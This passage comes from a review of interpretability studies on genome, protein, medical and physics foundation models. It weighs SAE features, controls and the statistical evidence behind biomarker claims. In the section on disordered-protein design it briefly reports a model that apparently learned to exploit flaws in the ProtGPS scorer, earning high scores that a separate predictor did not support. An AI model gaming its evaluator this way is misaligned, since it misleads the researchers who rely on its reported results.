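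Ali also distinguished places where a transcription factor binds from places that only contain its binding pattern, which many studies don't do. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) matched features to binding sites on human chromosome 14 from JASPAR, a collection of binding patterns. These sites are predicted from the DNA sequence, so a match shows that a feature detects the pattern, whether or not a transcription factor binds there in a living cell.

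"Matched composition" can also mean different things. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) points out that the standard advice doesn't specify a matching rule, and that a poor rule changes the results. The study sorts binding sites by GC content into bins two percentage points wide, then draws other DNA sequences until each bin has as many of them as binding sites.

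GC content is only the simplest measure of composition. A stronger baseline counts how often each short word of *k* letters, called a *k*-mer, occurs in a sequence. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) measures how much the activations of five genome models add to the predictions of such a baseline. It calls the baseline a minimal control, because older methods also use the positions of *k*-mers and allow for mismatches.

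In the phage tests, when Lindsey and colleagues shuffled the letters of each sequence, which preserves GC content, the models' MCC fell to between 0 and 0.13. This is good evidence that the models don't rely mainly on GC content. But shuffling also destroys the original short words, so the models could still be relying on word frequencies.

### Random networks and shuffled labels

Random networks can score surprisingly well on biological tasks, as they did in the SAE tests on language models. Lindsey and colleagues trained linear probes and small neural networks to distinguish phage from bacterial DNA, using activations from genome models and from copies with random weights. GENERanno's best Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.979 with trained weights and 0.418 with random ones. The Nucleotide Transformer's best was 0.951 with trained weights and 0.583 with random ones. Training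 clearly helped, but an MCC of 0.5 on this task would not have been evidence that a model had learned anything. Some earlier studies had found that genome models were no better than random networks on most tasks, which Lindsey and colleagues attribute to benchmarks that were too easy.

One control for individual features is to shuffle the positions where they are active. Setlur and colleagues tested whether the shape of the protein chain around each amino acid predicts where a feature of ESM-2 is active. They compared the prediction's accuracy before and after shuffling the active positions within each protein, and corrected for testing thousands of features. In the last layer, shape was a significant predictor for 94.5% of features, compared with 67.7% for labels from InterPro, a collection of protein databases. Shape also separated some features that shared an InterPro label, which suggests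 that the label was too broad.

A feature can count towards the 94.5% with a very weak prediction, as Setlur and colleagues acknowledge. Features typically fire on about 1% of a protein's amino acids, and the median score after shuffling was 0.007 on a scale that goes up to 1. Shuffling also breaks up the runs of neighbouring positions on which features often fire. Because the shape of the chain changes gradually, almost any property that varies smoothly could have an advantage over the shuffled version. Sliding the whole pattern of activity along the chain would be a stricter control, because it would keep the runs intact.

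### Changing features in the model

*Hidden State Genomics* reports that matches between features and annotations were inconsistent across the 24 layers of the Nucleotide Transformer and insufficient for causal conclusions. Parsan and colleagues steered against a feature associated with water-repelling amino acids while ESMFold predicted the structure of myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The predicted surface exposed to water grew by 31.5%. Steering also increased exposure when ESMFold received the correct amino acid sequence, so the effect didn't depend on changing the sequence. These results fit the interpretation of the feature, but they cover only one feature in one protein, and Parsan and colleagues note that simpler methods might have had the same effect.

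Other studies compared their interventions with random features, much as the Leela studies used random vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* found that steering a model of chromatin (the packaged form of DNA in cells) with selected features closed 11.2% of the targeted gap in predictions, 4.5 times as much as steering with random features.

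In October 2026, Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling of Intrinsically Disordered Protein Regions by Reinforcing Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used a random control in protein design. Disordered regions are parts of proteins that don't fold into a fixed shape, and some of them help direct a protein to a particular part of the cell. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. Train a protein language model on 54 million disordered regions, and an SAE with 16,384 features on its activations.
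2. For each part of the cell, select the 30 features that are most over-represented in proteins found there.
3. Train the language model further, rewarding it for sequences that activate those features.
4. Repeat step 3 with 30 random features, and compare the results.

ProtGPS, another neural network, then predicted how likely each new sequence was to go to the intended place. The table gives its average scores, out of a maximum of 1. The last column gives the scores for sequences from the selected features after the researchers shuffled their amino acids.

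| Intended place | Original model | Random features | Selected features | Selected, then shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Chromosome | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Nuclear speckle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Stress granule | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| P-body | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Nuclear pore complex | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The selected features did much better than random ones for five of the six places. For P-bodies, small clusters of RNA and protein, they did worse than both the random features and the original model. The random features' P-body scores also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.40 over three sets, which is possible only if one set scored about 0.7 or more. The control was somewhat weak because the model learned to activate only 55–61% of the random features, compared with 69–99% of the selected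 ones. Part of the difference in scores could therefore come from how many features it activated.

For stress granules and P-bodies, shuffling the amino acids raised the scores, so their original order was not helping. Composition also mattered in a separate test on sequences meant to switch genes on. The shuffled designs had a predicted strength of 8.73, lower than the 11.16 of the unshuffled designs but higher than the 5.34 of natural sequences.

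All of these scores come from other models. ProtGPS was trained on the same proteins that Liu and colleagues used to select the features, so they also used DeepLoc, a separate predictor that distinguishes the nucleus from the rest of the cell, and it broadly supported the results. They also showed that high scores can be misleading. When they trained their model directly on ProtGPS scores, its sequences for the nuclear pore complex scored 0.99 on ProtGPS, but DeepLoc gave them only a 0.22 probability of going to the nucleus, half the probability it gave the original model's sequences. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to exploit flaws in ProtGPS. They acknowledge that only experiments can show whether their designs work.

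### Which checks have reached the laboratory?

Most of the laboratory evidence for these features comes from experiments other scientists had already done. Hou and colleagues, for example, used experimentally verified motifs. They also used deep mutational scans, in which a laboratory makes many mutated versions of a protein and measures how well each one works. If a feature marks the important parts of a protein, mutations where it is most active should do the most damage. Across 177 scans, the best feature for each scan had a median rank correlation of 0.41 with the damage at each position. Picking the best feature afterwards inflates this figure. A more impressive result is that one feature, f8824, had a median correlation of 0.36 across the scans.

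Hou and colleagues also used scans of 412 protein domains to select features related to stability. They chose 1,404 features using 70% of the domains and tested them on the rest, whose sequences were quite different. Predictions from these features had a median correlation of 0.61 with measured stability, compared with 0.43 for ESM-2's ordinary predictions on the full set of domains. Because the test domains were separate, this is good evidence for the selected features as a group, but not for an interpretation of any one of them.

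*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* tested labelled features against mutational scans without training on them. Proteins lost more function in the laboratory when a mutation pushed a labelled feature below its normal level at more positions. The features therefore predicted independent measurements, but a harmful mutation may disturb many features at once, whatever their labels.

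New experiments designed to test a feature are harder to find. Hou and colleagues used their features to design more stable proteins but evaluated the designs only by computer, and Ali's tests were also entirely computational. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* comes close to a testable claim. Some of the features associated with heat-resistant nanobodies (small antibody fragments) marked amino acids already known to stabilise them, while others marked amino acids whose role nobody had characterised. A laboratory could replace those amino acids one at a time and measure the temperature at which each altered nanobody unfolds.

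## When does a finding inside a scientific model hold in nature?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a mechanism found inside a scientific model as a source of hypotheses about the world. The model may work differently from the process that generated its data, so only independent evidence can show that the two correspond. Most of the evidence so far concerns only the models, but an experiment that measured when altered nanobodies unfold would test a claim about proteins.

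Suppose a model detects a disease from blood samples, and a tool reports that the model relies on a particular signal. Whether the model relies on that signal and whether the signal is a real marker of the disease are separate questions. The model may rely on a signal that isn't a real marker, as with the model that relied on a hospital's stamp to read X-rays. The tool might also name a signal that tracks the disease but that the model ignores. A study of new patients would then confirm the marker, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the tool had explained the model.

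A marker also isn't necessarily a cause. Fever is a good marker of infection, but lowering it doesn't remove the infection. Data from new patients can show that something is a marker, but showing that it is a cause usually requires an intervention.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

The best-known attempt to go from a model's internals to a new marker dates from January 2026. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, had trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and its methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and a classifier built on Pleiades uses these fragments to detect Alzheimer's disease. It learned from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Goodfire, a company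 that develops interpretability tools, investigated what the classifier relied on:

1. Probes on Pleiades' last layer could read each fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its place in the genome less well.
2. An SAE split the same activations into features, and gradients estimated how much each one affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.
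3. The activations followed a U-shaped curve as length increased. The curve changed shape at lengths that biologists already knew to be significant, such as 167 letters, the amount of DNA associated with one of the protein spools it winds around.
4. The researchers calculated seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidates. They resampled the 81 people 100 times and kept the 11 candidates that their procedure selected at least 90 times.
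5. They combined these 11 in a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted to a probability, and tested it on 25 people from another study, called OPTIMA.

Goodfire had expected methylation to dominate, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's disease.

The first three steps concern the model. The gradients are better evidence of what the classifier uses than the probes are, but they only estimate the effect of each feature. A feature that correlates with length may also respond to something else. A more direct test, which Goodfire does not report, would be to trim all the fragments to the same length and see whether the original classifier stopped working.

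The last two steps are about the disease. The simple classifier learned from people's diagnoses, so it could have done just as well if Pleiades had not used fragment length. Its success gives evidence that length is a marker of the disease, but little evidence about whether Goodfire explained Pleiades correctly.

### What 25 people can show

Goodfire applied the same selection procedure to measures of methylation and to estimates of which cell types the fragments came from. The table gives the results on the 25 people.

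| Measures in the classifier | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's disease, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of one person with the disease and one without. An AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the classifier gave the person with the disease the higher score in about 122 of those pairs. The interval runs from about 87 pairs to 148. It excludes an AUROC of 0.5, so fragment length probably carries some information, but the test could be anywhere from nearly useless to excellent.

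The results also don't establish that length is better than methylation. The interval for methylation reaches 0.79, slightly above the estimate for length. If the two estimates were independent, a gap of 0.23 would arise by chance about one time in six. Both estimates come from the same 25 people, so a paired comparison would be more appropriate, but Goodfire doesn't give one. Combining all three kinds of measure raises the classifier's score from 0.78 to 0.84, an increase too small to interpret.

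Goodfire also ran its final classifier on data from people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51 (interval 0.41 to 0.62). This is evidence against a strong signal shared by all diseases that damage the brain. However, a classifier that failed on unfamiliar data would also score about 0.5. Including people with Alzheimer's disease in the same dataset would have distinguished between these explanations.

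The way clinics collect blood could also produce a difference. If patients' samples waited longer in the laboratory than other people's, blood cells could break down and release DNA into them. Goodfire reduced this risk by ranking the regions within each person, which removes any change that affects all regions equally but not one that affects some more than others. A bias present only in the first study should also have disappeared in the OPTIMA group, though the two studies could share a bias.

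Goodfire acknowledges most of these problems. It describes the work as an early proof of concept, notes the small sample and narrow population, and says fragment length may reflect either real pathology or confounders. It also said validation in larger cohorts was under way. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published results from that validation.

A useful marker would also have to add something to existing tests. By September 2026, the US drug regulator had cleared four blood tests for Alzheimer's, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026). One measures pTau217, a form of the protein tau. UNM Rainforest Innovations (2026), which promotes a competing RNA test, reports an AUROC of 0.877 for pTau217 in a different and larger group. The figures aren't directly comparable, but fragment length would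 need to detect cases that pTau217 misses, or be cheaper.

### Searching hospital records for markers

In November 2026, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, applied a similar idea to 41,628 patients who had abdominal CT scans. They used foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on large datasets, to turn each patient's scans, radiology reports and laboratory results into vectors. Their system, Glyph, then searches the vectors for markers:

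1. It trains SAEs on data from 14,652 patients at one hospital, which gave 4,285 features.
2. It tests whether each feature predicts any of 141 diagnoses one to four years after the scan, a total of 4,285 × 141 = 604,185 combinations.
3. It keeps associations with a *p*-value below 0.05/604,185, or about 8 × 10⁻⁸, so that the whole search has at most a 5% chance of producing even one false positive. This left 4,463 associations involving 397 features.
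4. It repeats the tests in other groups of patients, with a less strict threshold.
5. It adjusts each association for age, smoking and other background variables, and for ten related features.

Of the 4,463 associations, 69.3% held in a separate group of 3,667 patients and 74.3% held in 17,224 patients at another site. At a third site, in another state, the rate was 54.7% among the associations the researchers could test. These rates are good evidence that the associations aren't flukes of one hospital's data.

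However, many were not independent markers. Only 26.8% remained after the adjustment at the original hospital. A feature for ascites (fluid in the abdomen) lost 54 of its 68 associations. Ascites can predict liver cancer because cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) causes the fluid and raises the risk of cancer. A feature for cirrhosis kept six of its nine associations with liver disease.

Replication can't remove a bias that all hospitals share. One feature based on heart recordings predicted later heart problems, but Holland and colleagues suspect that doctors ordered the recordings because they were already concerned about heart disease. Such a feature could predict diagnoses at every hospital and still reflect only how doctors choose whom to test. The diagnosis codes also make timing uncertain, since a disease first recorded after the scan may already have been present.

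To judge novelty, the researchers chose 21 diagnoses and had an AI agent screen 342,647 medical papers for known markers. The agent found 411 markers that they could test in their data. They compared predictions from these markers alone with predictions that also used ten Glyph features per diagnosis. Adding the features raised the average AUROC from 0.749 to 0.774 on patients held out from the search. AUROC did not improve significantly for Alzheimer's disease (0.840 to 0.842) or dementia (0.871 to 0.870).

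The increase shows that the features contain information missing from the 411 markers. It does not show that the features are previously unknown markers, because the agent may have missed papers and some published markers require tests that these patients never had. The features that improved predictions of one kind of heart failure included an enlarged spleen and excess urea in the blood. Doctors know both findings well, so only their connection with this disease could be new.

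A feature called I87 is a better candidate for something new. It appears in CT scans and predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, 52 of them even after adjustment. It correlates with earlier gallbladder removal, but this didn't explain its predictions. Holland and colleagues think the image model may have learned a pattern that nobody has recognised. Radiologists can't yet say what the feature means, just as the grandmasters couldn't name AlphaZero's concepts, but researchers can check its predictions against later diagnoses without relying on expert opinion.

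Nearly all of Glyph's tests show which features predict disease in patients, whether or not the foundation models use those features. Glyph therefore treats the models as measuring instruments, and it could succeed even if SAEs did a poor job of explaining how the models work.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (July 2026) object more generally that interpretability explains the model, not the world. Training rewards accurate predictions, and a model may have many ways to make them without representing the mechanism that produced the data. If the mechanism isn't in the model, even a perfect tool can't find it there. They cite a study of models trained on gene activity in single cells, in which the models' internal circuits reflected which genes tend to be active together instead of which genes control which.

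In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use an example from physics, where the right answer is known. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance (*R*² above 0.9999). The researchers then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, which makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them.

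The test relies on the idea that someone who knows a law can generalise from very little data. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. In five samples of new systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

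As a control, they repeated the exercise with a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The program recovered Newton's law from every sample, so neither the search nor the data caused the earlier failure.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same approach to Othello. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board position, trained models on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether the models gave the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and one with no previous training scored 0.71. Yet linear probes can read the board almost perfectly from Othello models like the one used to test SAEs. Apparently, a model can contain accurate information about the board without using it to learn a new task. The models tended instead to treat boards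 as similar if they allowed the same next moves.

These tests don't use activations, so they don't test interpretability tools. They also require the researcher to specify the correct theory in advance, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, which is impossible when the aim is to discover that theory.

### Ellipses or forces?

The failure may have more to do with how this model received its data than with prediction in general. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the original network and found that it had only a rough map of space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

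Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on exact coordinates, with some noise added to make the models more robust. They used linear probes to look for two descriptions of an orbit, Newton's force and the shape of Kepler's ellipse. The table shows how well the probes could read each description, measured by *R*².

| Previous positions the model could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
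| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a model can fit an ellipse and continue along it. With only two, the natural calculation is

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²,

which requires the force, because acceleration is force divided by mass. The models that saw more positions made better long-range predictions, so choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing the one that represented ellipses more accurately than forces.

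The probe results are weaker evidence of Newtonian physics than the force test. They show that the information is present in the models, but Liu and colleagues didn't intervene on it or test whether the models could apply it to a new task. All their planets also orbit the same sun, so the models never had to learn how force depends on the sun's mass. The researchers showed the model only two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need no more. Posner and colleagues want future models to favour simple, reusable mechanisms during training, but nobody could choose such a restriction this way if the law were unknown.

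The ellipses are still a real regularity of planetary motion, and a perfect tool applied to the model given 100 positions would find them, although not the reason for them. The objection is therefore strongest against claims about causes. A blood test only has to work on new patients, so it could rely on a regularity as superficial as Kepler's. But a drug that targeted a marker with no causal role would probably fail.

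### Choosing which hypotheses to test

Goodfire replies to such objections that interpretability is useful for "hypothesis triage". According to its *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, Prima Mente needed to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before testing any experimentally. On this view, the tool can be wrong about nature, and even partly wrong about the model, as long as it suggests better candidates than researchers would otherwise have chosen.

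This weaker claim still needs evidence, and a single successful marker provides very little. In the Alzheimer's case, the model suggested one kind of signal and earlier research suggested two. If exactly one of the three worked, a random choice would have found it one time in three. Researchers also already used fragment length to detect cancer, so it was not an obscure idea.

A better test would follow many candidates from each source. Suppose researchers tested 50 suggestions from a model and 50 from experts with the same data and budget, and 15 of the model's suggestions and 5 of the experts' held up in new patients. A difference that large would arise by chance only 2% or 3% of the time. The researchers would have to fix both lists before seeing the new data, and count the failures.

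Glyph comes closest to this comparison. For each diagnosis, Holland and colleagues took the ten features and the ten published markers that performed best at the original hospital. In new patients, 64.8% of the features' associations held, compared with 41.2% for the published markers. But they chose the features from hundreds of candidates and the published markers from an average of about 20. They had also picked the diagnoses partly because the foundation models predicted them well. For categories based on ordinary diagnosis codes, 54.8% of associations held, which was not significantly different from the result for Glyph's features (*p* = 0.062). Much of the benefit may therefore come from searching a large set of patient data, with or without interpretability.

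Rediscovering known traits provides another kind of evidence. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on an image model and ranked the features by how well they separated closely similar butterfly subspecies. Each feature's score was 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|, so 1 meant perfect separation and 0 meant none. The only labels were the subspecies names, yet the highest-ranked features included markings that experts use to tell the subspecies apart. The method can therefore bring a real difference to the top of a long list, but this result doesn't establish how often an unfamiliar feature near the top would also be real. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

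Researchers could make rediscovery a harder test by training a model only on data collected before a medical marker was discovered, then checking how highly the tool ranks that marker among all the candidates. Repeating this for many markers would give a success rate based on known answers, which researchers could compare with the success rate of a simple statistical search of the same data. But people eventually found all of these markers by other means, so the rate might not apply to markers they would miss without the tool.
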